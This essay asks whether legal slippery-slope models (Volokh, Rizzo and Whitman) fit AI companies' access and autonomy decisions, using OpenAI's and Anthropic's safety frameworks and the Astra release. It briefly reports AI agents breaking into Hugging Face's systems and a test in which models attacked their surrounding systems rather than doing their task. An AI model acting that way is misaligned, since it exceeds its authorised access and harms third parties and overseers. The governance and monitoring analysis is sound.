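# Do legal slippery-slope models fit companies' decisions to deploy AI?

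## Legal models of the slippery slope and what they assume

Someone making a slippery slope argument opposes a step that is acceptable in itself because they think it makes a worse step more likely later. People make this argument against gun registration, limits on speech, assisted suicide and much else. Some scholars dismiss it as a fallacy. Others have tried to work out when and how the first step leads to the worse one, mainly in legislatures and courts.

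Companies that develop AI systems face choices with a similar structure. They decide who may use a system or one of its capabilities (access), and how much the system may do without a person approving each action (autonomy). A company might offer a capability to a few selected partners and, a year later, to every paying customer. It might let a coding agent suggest changes, then make them, then run them unattended. The legal models could help show whether the first step in such a sequence causes the last or only precedes it. But product launches involve no popular vote or judicial opinion, so it matters what the models assume.

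### Volokh's definition and his question

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh deliberately defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a first decision, A, which you may well like, has the effect of "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about" a second decision, B, which you oppose. Position 0 is the state before either decision.

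Under this definition, B need not be a more extreme version of A, and A need not logically require B. Being able to draw a clear line between the two doesn't help much unless the other people who will decide on B are likely to draw it there. The definition covers only other people's decisions. In a footnote, Volokh sets aside the fear that supporting A will lead you to support B yourself.

Volokh writes for someone who likes A, opposes B and has to decide whether to back A anyway. That person needs to know how good A is, how bad B is, and how likely A is to lead others to adopt B. Volokh concentrates on the likelihood. He also acknowledges that A can make B less likely. Gun registration, for example, might energise gun owners and make them better at fighting further controls.

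Slippage means that B happened and would not have happened without A, which is hard to show. England, New York City and Australia confiscated some guns after introducing registration, but Volokh concedes that nobody can be sure registration helped cause the confiscation. For this reason, he mostly uses hypothetical cases modelled on real controversies, although he would have liked to use case studies. His mechanisms are therefore plausible ways for A to lead to B, and he does not measure how often they occur.

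### Seven mechanisms

In a cost-lowering slope, A supplies information, tools or experience that make B cheaper to carry out. With a gun register, the police know which houses to search, so confiscation costs less even if nobody has changed their mind about whether it is right. An enforcement-need slope starts when people flout A. Once marijuana is banned, some voters who would rather have kept it legal may prefer strict enforcement to open contempt for the law.

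Equality slopes arise when A treats similar cases differently and some people dislike the difference more than they dislike either extreme. For example, a state that pays for places at secular private schools comes under pressure to pay for religious ones. Volokh reads the Dutch rulings on assisted suicide as an equality slope. The courts first accepted it for terminally ill patients, then for others in unbearable suffering, and eventually for a woman grieving for her two sons.

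On an attitude-altering slope, people change their views because of what they infer from a law. Someone who knows nothing about peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, may sensibly assume that Congress consulted experts before banning it and conclude that it is probably dangerous. A can also make B look moderate by shifting the range of options under discussion. In an experiment Volokh cites, half of the subjects chose a mid-priced camera over a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive model, 72% of another group chose the mid-priced camera.

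Small-change tolerance occurs because voters, journalists and legislators have little time, so they let minor changes pass. Together, these can add up to a change they would have fought if it had been proposed all at once.

Political-power slopes change who has a say. Volokh imagines a public split evenly between gun owners, who oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, and non-owners, who favour it by 75 to 25, so opponents have 52.5% of the vote. If costly training requirements shrink the owners' share to 40%, opposition falls to 47%, although neither group has changed its views. In a political-momentum slope, a movement's apparent strength changes. When the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, in 1991, supporters took the vote as proof that the gun lobby could lose, and legislators who had been unsure of the lobby's power had reason to lower their estimates of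 it.

A given slope may involve several of these routes or none. For the path from registration to confiscation, Volokh finds only the cost-lowering routes fairly plausible. The register makes searches cheaper and may also supply the legal grounds for them.

### Why the middle position can be unstable

Volokh concedes that slippage would be unlikely if voters and legislators were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and held single-peaked preferences. Suppose the options are placed in a row, with the status quo (0) first, then a first step (A), then a further step (B). Preferences are single-peaked when everyone has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Supporters of 0 then prefer A to B, and supporters of B prefer A to 0. If neither group has a majority, moderates who favour A can join B's supporters to move from 0 to A, then join 0's supporters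 to block B, which stays unpopular after A is adopted if it was unpopular before.

A multi-peaked preference breaks this arrangement because its holder prefers both extremes to the middle. In an example from Volokh's 2002 draft, 0 is legal marijuana, A is a leniently enforced ban and B is a strictly enforced one. Any change needs about 55% support, because real legislatures have obstacles such as a second chamber, an executive signature and a general bias towards the status quo.

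| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| 0, A, B | 10% |
| 0, B, A | 20% |
| A, 0, B | 20% |
| A, B, 0 | 10% |
| B, 0, A | 10% |
| B, A, 0 | 30% |

A proposal to go straight from 0 to the strict ban (B) fails because only 50% rank B above 0. The lenient ban (A) passes with 60%. Once it is in force, the strict ban also passes, because 60% rank B above A. A return to 0 then fails with 50%. No voter has changed their ranking, but the 20% who wanted the lenient ban and ranked the strict one last have helped bring about the strict ban by voting for the lenient one. This happens even though only 30% of the electorate hold multi-peaked preferences. Volokh treats cost-lowering slopes as a special case of the same pattern, with police street cameras as his example.

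The other departure from the ideal world is that voters have limited attention. A single vote rarely decides anything and studying policy takes time, so voters reasonably rely on rules of thumb. They assume that an existing law is probably sound, that a small change can be left to the experts, and that a movement that has just won is strong. Each of these rules gives A some influence over B. Volokh conjectures that laws shape attitudes most where people lack strong views, trust the institution that made the law and consider the subject complicated. He calls these conjectures plausible but unproven.

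A majority may favour A but fail to get it because swing voters fear it will lead to B. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, and argues that a firm constitutional limit on B can make A easier to pass.

### Slopes of arguments, and slopes for one person

Volokh starts from people's preferences and votes, while the economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, start from the reasons people give. Because people in law, ethics and public policy have to justify what they do, Rizzo and Whitman treat a slippery slope primarily as a series of arguments, in which accepting one justification makes it easier to accept the next.

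They arrange arguments on four levels. Rules guide decisions, theories justify rules, and a research program (a loose set of shared assumptions) limits which theories people will take seriously. In their example, a student asks for a make-up exam without a doctor's note, and the professor refuses, citing the rule. The student answers that a great-aunt has died and that the rule exists to accommodate good reasons, which moves the dispute up to the rule and its purpose. If the professor replied that the rule's purpose was his own convenience, he would be contradicting what nearly everyone in a university accepts. The levels matter because a slope blocked on one can reopen on another. For example, a fixed cut-off settles individual cases only until somebody asks why it was set at that point.

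Rizzo and Whitman then separate processes that one isolated person, a Robinson Crusoe, could undergo from those that need several people. They put only one process in the Crusoe class, the "sorites with precedent", named after the Greek word for a heap. For example, a decider might rate cases from 0, the clearest case against acting, to 1, the clearest case for it. The decider treats two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart, and follows precedent. Having acted at 0.95, the decider acts at 0.9, then at 0.85, and eventually at 0.1, where action is plainly wrong. Each comparison was fair, but the decider wrongly assumed that similarity carries over from one end of the chain to the other.

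The remaining three processes involve several deciders:

- Altered incentives: public health care makes one person's risky habits expensive for everybody else, and taxpayers who once disliked the idea of regulating diets begin to see the point of it.
- Separately validated propositions: 51% vote for generous welfare, and a different 51% then vote to restrict immigration because welfare is now generous. In Rizzo and Whitman's figures, 98% would have preferred the original position to the combination, but the costs of reversal can keep it in place.
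- Humean beneficence, after David Hume's contrast between kindness and justice: a compassionate judge makes an exception to a rule, and the exception lowers the reputational price of the next one for judges who are slightly less compassionate.

The boundary between one-person and many-person processes is less clear than this classification suggests. Rizzo and Whitman list altered incentives among the many-person processes, but they allow that the person who takes the later step may be "the same decisionmaker under different constraints". If doing A makes B easier, one person acting alone can slide from A to B. The people in the camera experiment were also choosing for themselves.

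This distinction matters for companies because, when one executive makes the final decision on both steps, no shifting majority can carry the company from A to B. Slippage must then come from a change in that person's costs, beliefs or standards, or from outside pressure. When several people share the decision, the voting models may partly apply. Volokh's definition can fit both arrangements, since the person who fears B may be an employee or customer with no vote, and the executive is then one of the "others".

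### Three objections to the whole idea

Rizzo and Whitman answer three objections about whether slippage makes sense for rational people. One, the automaton objection, is that we can simply refuse B when the time comes. They reply that A may have changed the advantages and drawbacks of B, and that accepting some arguments makes further ones harder to resist. Their main reply is that there is no single "we", because many people shape what happens next and none of them controls it. This main reply is strong for a legislature but much weaker when one person makes both decisions, though the other two replies still hold in that case.

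According to the imputation objection, if A really leads to a bad B, then A was a bad choice from the start, and a rational decision-maker would have seen that. Rizzo and Whitman answer that real decision-makers overlook distant consequences, and that the purpose of a slippery slope argument is to draw attention to them. The decision-maker may also not bear the harm. For example, a judge who bends a rule to be kind gets the satisfaction of having helped, while everyone is left with a weaker rule.

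The presentism objection is that if B looks attractive later, today's distaste for it shouldn't count for more. One reply is that B may be the sensible choice in circumstances that we had good reason to avoid creating. Another is that people can care now about which values they or their successors will hold. Rizzo and Whitman admit to one kind of presentism, since anyone making a decision must judge by what they see and value at the time.

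These replies show that slippage is compatible with rational choice, but not how likely it is in a given case. According to Rizzo and Whitman, that likelihood depends on how the people involved actually come to accept arguments.

### The assumptions, and three possible verdicts

Most of the mechanisms lean on one or more of five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it does in the models | Where it matters most |
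|---|---|---|
| Many deciders who disagree | Lets the coalition for A differ from the coalition for B | Enforcement-need and equality slopes; cost-lowering slopes in their voting form |
| A threshold for change | Blocks the direct move to B, and later the way back | The same voting models |
| Inattentive voters | Makes people rely on rules of thumb | Small-change tolerance, attitude-altering and momentum slopes |
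| Law as a signal of what is right | Turns the existence of A into evidence for B | Attitude-altering slopes |
| A duty to give reasons | Makes it awkward to treat similar cases differently | Equality slopes among judges; sorites with precedent |

Political-power slopes need something further: deciders who answer to constituents whose numbers or influence A can change.

Volokh says in a footnote that much of his analysis may also apply to administrative and executive decisions, but that he has not looked at them closely. He means decisions by government, and company decisions are even further from the ones he analyzed. Applying his mechanisms to companies is therefore an inference, which has to be made separately for each mechanism, with three possible verdicts.

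A mechanism carries over if the assumptions it depends on hold in a company much as they do in a legislature or court. It needs a corporate counterpart if an assumption fails but another process inside or between companies has the same effect, as a rival's launch might have the effect of a precedent. If an assumption fails and nothing takes its place, the mechanism does not apply. Either of the first two verdicts requires an identifiable way in which taking A raises the chance that the company will take B.

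## Who decides on AI access and autonomy inside a company

To apply Volokh's models to a company, you need to know what its A and B are and who chooses them. Companies often widen access to a new AI model in steps. Staff test it in a sealed environment, then use it for their own work. Selected partners may get it next, then paying customers, then everyone. Decisions about autonomy can come at any point and often look smaller. A company might give an agent a web browser, let it run for hours instead of minutes, or ask the user to approve fewer of its actions.

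According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's models now pass through three stages: research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. AI companies publish the detailed rules in safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards a model needs before they develop or release it further.

### What triggers a review

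OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires a review when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a danger threshold that no earlier safeguards report covers. That includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only staff will use it. It also includes significant changes to an existing model's deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides whether the rules apply.

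Adding a tool or removing an approval prompt therefore triggers a new review only if the change is big enough to make the earlier reports outdated. Yet OpenAI lists compulsory human approval of an agent's actions as a possible safeguard against a misaligned model, so removing prompts can remove a safeguard. A team could remove that safeguard gradually, through changes that each seem too minor to send to the advisory group.

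OpenAI also lists gradual release to wider groups of users as a safeguard, because the company can watch for abuse at each stage. Someone who fears general release may instead see a limited release as the dangerous first step. Both could be right, since a trial with a few partners can reveal a reason to stop but can also make the next stage easier.

### From review to decision at OpenAI

Staff first test the model and send a report on its capabilities to the advisory group, which judges whether it has crossed a threshold. A model is rated High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. Models that create a new kind of threat are rated Critical and need safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many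 well-defended critical systems without human help.

A second report covers the safeguards. After reading it, the advisory group can ask for more tests or recommend release, stronger safeguards, or different release conditions, but it can't block a release by itself.

| Who | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Assesses the risk and makes a recommendation | Leadership appoints its members and can decide without it |
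| Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | The board may reverse the decision |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and demands reports | The framework does not require its approval before each release |

Employees can raise concerns about a possible breach and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but they have no veto. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit. The Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across the whole organisation, including the business, OpenAI Group.

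The framework does not specify who proposes a release. By the time a proposal reaches the advisory group, more junior employees have already decided what to build and which tools to connect to it. A slippery slope could therefore begin before the formal review, in choices outsiders never see.

### Anthropic's second approval

In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework". The company now produces Risk Reports, which include its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy its models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The reports assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, roughly how much Anthropic's own conduct adds to the danger that exists anyway. If a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, both the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve it.

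An early account, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described the Trust as five trustees whom Anthropic had tried to insulate from financial interest in its success. The trustees were to elect a majority of the board within four years. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

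In these special cases, two bodies have to agree in advance, which is a little like a bill needing to pass two chambers. The resemblance is limited because one body helps choose the other's members. At OpenAI, by contrast, the framework lets the board intervene but doesn't require it to approve every release.

### Who may change the rules

At OpenAI, the advisory group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore make the final decision, subject to the board, on both a release and the rule it has to meet. One clause already allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to a rival's release, under certain conditions.

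OpenAI has a somewhat tighter procedure for changing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The advisory group, executives and several senior officers, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and publishes them with a justification within 30 days.

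OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it had no Critical models and expected to update the rules before it had one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting them in August 2026, when it already suspected that a model called Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI therefore had to make decisions about Astra while deciding what its future rules should be.

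### One release: GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Under the framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it had not yet formally classified Astra as Critical, and it paused only internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

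The pause then turned into many smaller decisions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July, staff had begun checking research workloads one by one to see which could safely resume. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some Astra training and testing met the new standard, but a significant number of workloads remained paused. Safety and alignment work had priority in the move to more secure systems. The company's largest planned training run of its kind was still on hold.

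Staff far below the chief executive make some of the decisions to stop AI activity. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it classified the model as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, the models could attack the surrounding systems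 instead of solving their task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These were OpenAI's own tests, so the company produced much of the evidence for its own decision.

It planned to release Astra soon but restrict its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers would get those functions first, and a programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend them to more people working on cyber defence.

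The framework gave the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, but none of the three announcements names the person who made it or describes what the advisory group recommended. The judgement that the safeguards were sufficient comes closest to a single decision to go ahead. It depended on earlier decisions about which training could continue, and it did not settle how quickly the advanced functions would reach more people. The same process can also lead to a decision not to go ahead, as when OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

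OpenAI also left some decisions about autonomy until after launch. If a monitor pauses one of Astra's tasks, a user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who use Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI planned to keep adjusting these safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Each adjustment could let the model do a little more without a person stepping in, and OpenAI can make these changes without a new launch.

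This makes A and B harder to identify than in Volokh's examples. Suppose A is giving the advanced cyber functions to a few testers and B is giving them to a much wider group of defenders. Before it had done A, OpenAI announced that it intended to do B, so B alone would not show slippage, because the company might have done it anyway. A change of plan would be better evidence, for example if OpenAI had meant to exclude ordinary customers and then included them because the tests with defenders had gone well.

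### What the law asks of directors

Company law rarely settles whether a release should go ahead. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest, the court won't ask whether the decision was wise. So directors who studied the test results before approving a launch that went badly would usually be protected if shareholders sued. The rule does not protect the company from regulators, or from customers and others who sue it over the harm.

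Directors also have a duty of oversight. A court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, set out this duty in the *Caremark* case in 1996. Directors must try in good faith to ensure that serious problems reach the board, and must not knowingly ignore warnings. Shareholders rarely win these cases because they have to show bad faith. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), however, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed against directors of an ice cream maker after a deadly listeria outbreak. The shareholder had alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety.

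By analogy, an AI company's directors would probably face more legal risk if they had never asked about dangerous capabilities than if they had asked and gone ahead anyway. The duty gives them a reason to set up reviews, but it doesn't require the reviews to reach any particular conclusion.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations. Directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty makes it easier to justify a costly delay to a release but does little to force one, because in Delaware only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance, which excludes people who fear the effects of a release but own no shares.

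### How this differs from a legislature

The most obvious difference is the number of people who decide. At OpenAI, one person can make the final decision on both the limited release and the wider one. Others can influence the decision through advice, test results or objections, but nobody has to count their views as votes.

A company is also a hierarchy. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the advisers who review a release and can act without them. The framework specifies that the advisory group has no power to "filibuster", the American term for blocking a bill by refusing to end the debate. In a legislature, by contrast, a minority can often delay a measure that the legislature's leaders want. Only OpenAI's board has the formal power to overrule the chief executive, and it might not use that power.

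Decisions can also be much faster. OpenAI announced its pause on Astra work the morning after it reached its conclusion about the model, and 25 days later it announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. A chief executive doesn't have to meet a voting threshold, like the one in Volokh's marijuana example, to loosen or tighten limits on AI. The obstacles are practical, such as the cost of moving research to more secure systems, and may be greater for one than the other.

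Outsiders see much less of the process than they would in a legislature, and may not know who carries out the reviews. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while OpenAI said the team still existed. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work from inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, said that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

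Finally, appeal courts normally publish reasons for their decisions, but companies have no general duty to do so. The new rules in California and the European Union narrow this difference. To meet them, OpenAI records why it considers a model's most serious risks acceptable and publishes details of its assessments. But these rules concern severe risks from the most capable models, and they don't require a company to explain every tool it adds or every approval prompt it removes. For many increases in autonomy, there may be no public record of whether the previous increase was a reason for the decision.

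## Whether voting models work for a chief executive or a management committee

A company can leave launch decisions such as A and B to a committee rather than one person, and a chief executive can routinely follow the majority view of advisers. Three managers can then slide from A to B much as the voters do in Volokh's example of police cameras on street lamps.

### The street-camera vote

In this example, 0 is no cameras, A is cameras without face recognition, whose tapes the police reuse after about a day, and B is cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. Volokh supposes that, if cost didn't matter, 20% of voters would want no cameras, 20% would want A but not B, and 60% would want B. However, 30% of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. This produces four rankings of the options. Any change needs 55% of the vote.

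| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of voters | 0 to B | 0 to A | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, A, B: "no surveillance", or "A would be fine but costs too much" | 26% | No | No | No |
| 0, B, A: "too expensive, but if we pay, let's get full use of them" | 18% | No | No | Yes |
| A, 0, B: "limited surveillance and no more" | 14% | No | Yes | No |
| B, A, 0: "full surveillance, whatever it costs" | 42% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
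| **Total in favour** | | **42%** | **56%** | **60%** |

The 18% who rank the options 0, B, A decide the outcome. They vote against limited cameras because of the cost. Once the police have bought the cameras, that objection disappears, and these voters would rather have full surveillance than leave expensive equipment half used. They join the 42% who already wanted B. The 14% who wanted limited surveillance gave A the votes it needed, but they end up with B, the option they like least.

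This can't happen if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. If 30% want no cameras, 40% want limited cameras and 30% want full surveillance, limited cameras pass with 70%, but full surveillance then gets only 30%.

The three votes in the table would come out the same way under a simple majority as under the 55% threshold, which makes the example easier to apply to companies. The law professors Hayden and Bodie (2009) write in *Arrow's Theorem and the Exclusive Shareholder Franchise* that Delaware law lets a board decide by a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting, unless the company's own rules require more.

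Volokh says that a later proposal to take the cameras down would fail. By their original rankings, 58% of voters prefer 0 to B, which would be enough to pass it, but the 18% no longer want to go back once the money is spent, so only 40% would vote for removal. So A leads to B without anyone changing their mind about surveillance, but B lasts only because some voters see the costs differently.

### A launch committee of three

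Suppose a company has built a new AI agent and must choose between no release (0), a trial with a few selected partners (A), and release to every paying customer (B). The heads of safety, finance and product decide by majority vote.

Safety ranks the options A, 0, B because it thinks a trial would reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, but a general release would be too dangerous. Finance ranks them 0, B, A. It doubts that the agent will make money, and it likes the trial least because the company would have to vet each partner and pay for servers and support while earning very little. Volokh calls a similar process an administration cost slope, in which people abandon a middle position because it takes too much work to apply. Product ranks the options B, A, 0 because it wants as wide a release as possible.

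| Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to B | Product | Safety, finance | Fails |
| 0 to A | Safety, product | Finance | Passes |
| A to B | Finance, product | Safety | Passes |
| B to 0 | Safety, finance | Product | Passes, unless a ranking has changed |

Safety voted for a trial and got the general release it had ranked last. But with these rankings, the committee would then vote to withdraw the agent, and could later approve another trial. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which each option loses a majority vote to one of the others, so no result is stable.

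The company stays at B only if something changes on the way there. If it has already paid for the servers and hired the support staff, a general release may bring in more than its remaining costs. Finance then prefers B to 0, and only safety wants to withdraw.

Volokh's model of a court contains the same three rankings. Nine judges decide whether the constitution protects insulting epithets. Under position 0, it protects all of them. Under A, the government may punish only bigoted ones, and under B, it may punish any of them. Four judges rank the options B, A, 0. The other five all prefer 0 to B, but at least one of them ranks A first, and at least one ranks A last because it singles out bigoted epithets.

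A direct move to B loses by five votes to four, but the court can still reach B by first adopting A. The five judges who oppose B could then reverse the decision, but B stays if even one of them follows the new precedent despite disagreeing with it.

Money already spent can therefore change finance's position, as precedent changes that judge's. The judge still thinks 0 would be better but feels bound by the earlier decision, whereas finance is free to choose and has worked out that B is now the better deal.

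### How likely the committee's problem is

The three members of a committee can each rank three options in six ways, which gives 216 combinations of rankings. In six of these, the committee would reject B, accept A and then accept B. If every combination were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 36, or about 3%. Real rankings aren't random, though. People in safety, finance and product have different jobs, which might make these six combinations more common, but they share an employer, which might make them rarer.

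The corporate law scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that shareholders should be a company's only voters because they all want profit and so rank options similarly. They warned that a company that makes inconsistent choices "is likely to self-destruct". Hayden and Bodie reply that people who agree on the goal can still disagree about how to reach it.

They imagine three equal groups of shareholders in the internet company Yahoo, all of whom want to make money. The first prefers a merger with Microsoft, then an alliance with Microsoft, then an alliance with Google. The second prefers the Google alliance, then the merger, then the Microsoft alliance. The third worries about a clash of corporate cultures and prefers the Microsoft alliance, then the Google alliance, then the merger. Two-thirds of the shareholders therefore prefer the merger to the Microsoft alliance, the Microsoft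 alliance to the Google alliance, and the Google alliance to the merger, though it is a different two-thirds each time. The launch committee could get stuck in the same way even if all three managers cared only about the company's profits.

When rankings form a cycle, the person who controls the agenda can control the result. Suppose the launch committee compares two options, then compares the winner with the third and stops. The option that enters last always wins. Starting with 0 against A leads to B, starting with A against B leads to 0, and starting with 0 against B leads to A. A product team that proposes a trial first and a general release later has chosen the only order that ends in a general release, perhaps without meaning to.

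The safety manager could also foresee the problem and join the finance manager in voting against the trial. The company would then stay at 0, which the safety manager prefers to B. This is a small example of the slippery slope inefficiency, because the company would forgo a trial that two of the three managers think is better than nothing.

Members of a three-person management committee should find it easier than voters to foresee where a decision will lead, because they can ask each other what they want. Volokh suggests that busy voters be wary of even a modest proposal if its supporters are known to want more. A head of safety who has often heard the head of product argue for a general release may not need that rule of thumb.

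But B may not be an option yet when people vote on A. Volokh gives the example of a government that sends a few peacekeepers to a country where a civil war then breaks out. Withdrawal would look like abandonment, and the small force can no longer do its job, so the government sends a larger one that it would never have approved at the start. Similarly, a launch committee may approve a trial on the assumption that the agent will work under close supervision. If the partners then find that close supervision makes the agent too slow to be useful, the managers have to choose between cancelling the trial and letting the agent do more by itself. None of them had stated a view on that choice when they approved the trial.

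### Whose veto it is

If safety can veto any proposal, the trial still goes ahead, because safety and product want it. When product then proposes a general release, finance agrees but safety refuses, and the company stays at A. Safety can support the trial without fearing that it will lead to a general release, so the veto removes the inefficiency as well as the slippage.

The effects are very different if someone else has the veto. If finance has it, the trial never starts. If product has it, the company moves to A and then to B, and product blocks any attempt to withdraw. Adding a veto can therefore make slippage permanent, and a general rule that more people must agree doesn't show this.

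The veto holder must also be willing to use it. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, already gave a veto to the board rather than the Safety Advisory Group, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). A board veto prevents slippage only if the directors prefer A to B when they have to decide. If a chief executive can replace the head of safety, a veto that belongs to that job may pass to someone who ranks the options differently.

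People without a veto can still sometimes stop a release. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what kind of work it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off in which a model that respects its limits may also give up too easily, and said GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models.

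OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Releasing the earlier Astra model therefore didn't make the release of its successor inevitable. Neither outlet reported who made the final decision or whether other managers had wanted to go ahead, so we can't tell whether safety staff overcame a majority or persuaded everyone.

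### One chief executive with fixed preferences

Suppose instead that one chief executive makes every decision and never changes their ranking of the options. If they move from 0 to A, they prefer A to 0. If they later move from A to B, they prefer B to A. If their preferences are consistent, they must also prefer B to 0, so B, A, 0 is the only one of the six possible rankings that fits both moves. They would therefore have chosen B at the start if it had been available.

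A committee, unlike a chief executive, has no single ranking of the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy four modest conditions of fairness and always give a consistent result. One condition is that no one person's ranking decides the outcome regardless of what everyone else wants. A company run entirely by one person violates that condition, but its choices can be as consistent as that person's preferences.

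The voting model therefore does not apply to a chief executive who decides alone and has fixed preferences. If that person releases a product to a few partners and then to everyone, they may have wanted a general release from the start and used the trial to prepare for it. OpenAI's plan for Astra's advanced cyber functions fits this explanation. If a chief executive did not want a general release at first, their costs or beliefs must have changed.

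But the model applies again if the chief executive does what most advisers recommend. The chief executive approves the trial because safety and product are in favour, then approves the general release because finance and product are, without ever asking whether B is better than 0. Although one person formally decides, the decisions follow the committee's shifting majorities. OpenAI's rules allow both ways of deciding.

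### New managers, new owners and changes of mind

Volokh's definition of a slippery slope concerns what others will do after a first decision, and those others can include the decision-maker's successor. A company's leadership can change within days. MediaNama reported that Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive five days after he was fired in 2023.

Replacing the chief executive isn't enough to create slippage, however. Suppose the first one ranks the options A, 0, B and starts a partner trial. A successor who ranks them B, A, 0 then releases the product to everyone. The successor would have done that even without the trial, because a person with a free choice picks their favourite option whatever the company is already doing.

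The trial matters if the successor can't reverse it. A successor who ranks the options 0, B, A, as finance did, would release nothing if there had been no trial. But if contracts with the partners prevent the company from withdrawing the product, only A and B are left, and the successor chooses B. The trial has then led to a general release, which was neither person's first choice and was the first chief executive's last. The voting model therefore applies to a sole decider only if a successor ranks the middle position last and something prevents a return to 0.

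A can also affect who the successor is. A board that is pleased with a trial may promote the manager who ran it, who may be keener than most on a wider release. The trial may also attract a new owner. Suppose a small company offers a medical AI system only to hospitals, and a larger company buys it to offer the system to the public. If the larger company made the purchase only because the system worked in hospitals, and would not have built one itself, the restricted release helped bring about the unrestricted one. The restricted release may have made little difference if the buyer was already building its own system.

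The same person can also change. Volokh sets this case aside, but a chief executive who expects pressure has reason to think of their later self almost as another person.

One possible example is Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access. When OpenAI announced its November agreements with evaluators, it described them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, and didn't mention the pledge. thezvi took this as a sign that the company was retreating from the stronger promise, but hoped to be wrong. It is unclear whether Altman's preferences had changed or such access had proved hard to arrange.

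Changes of mind can also make a company stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards to the later stages of training. It attributed this partly to the breach of Hugging Face's systems and partly to its models' growing capabilities, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Someone deciding whether to support A therefore can't assume that later managers will be more permissive, and has to consider whether A itself is likely to make them more permissive or stricter.

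### When users break the rules

Enforcement-need slopes have the same preference structure as the street-camera vote. The swing voters in Volokh's marijuana example also rank the options 0, B, A. These slopes lead towards tighter control. In an AI company, A might be restricting who may use a capability, and B closely monitoring everyone who uses it.

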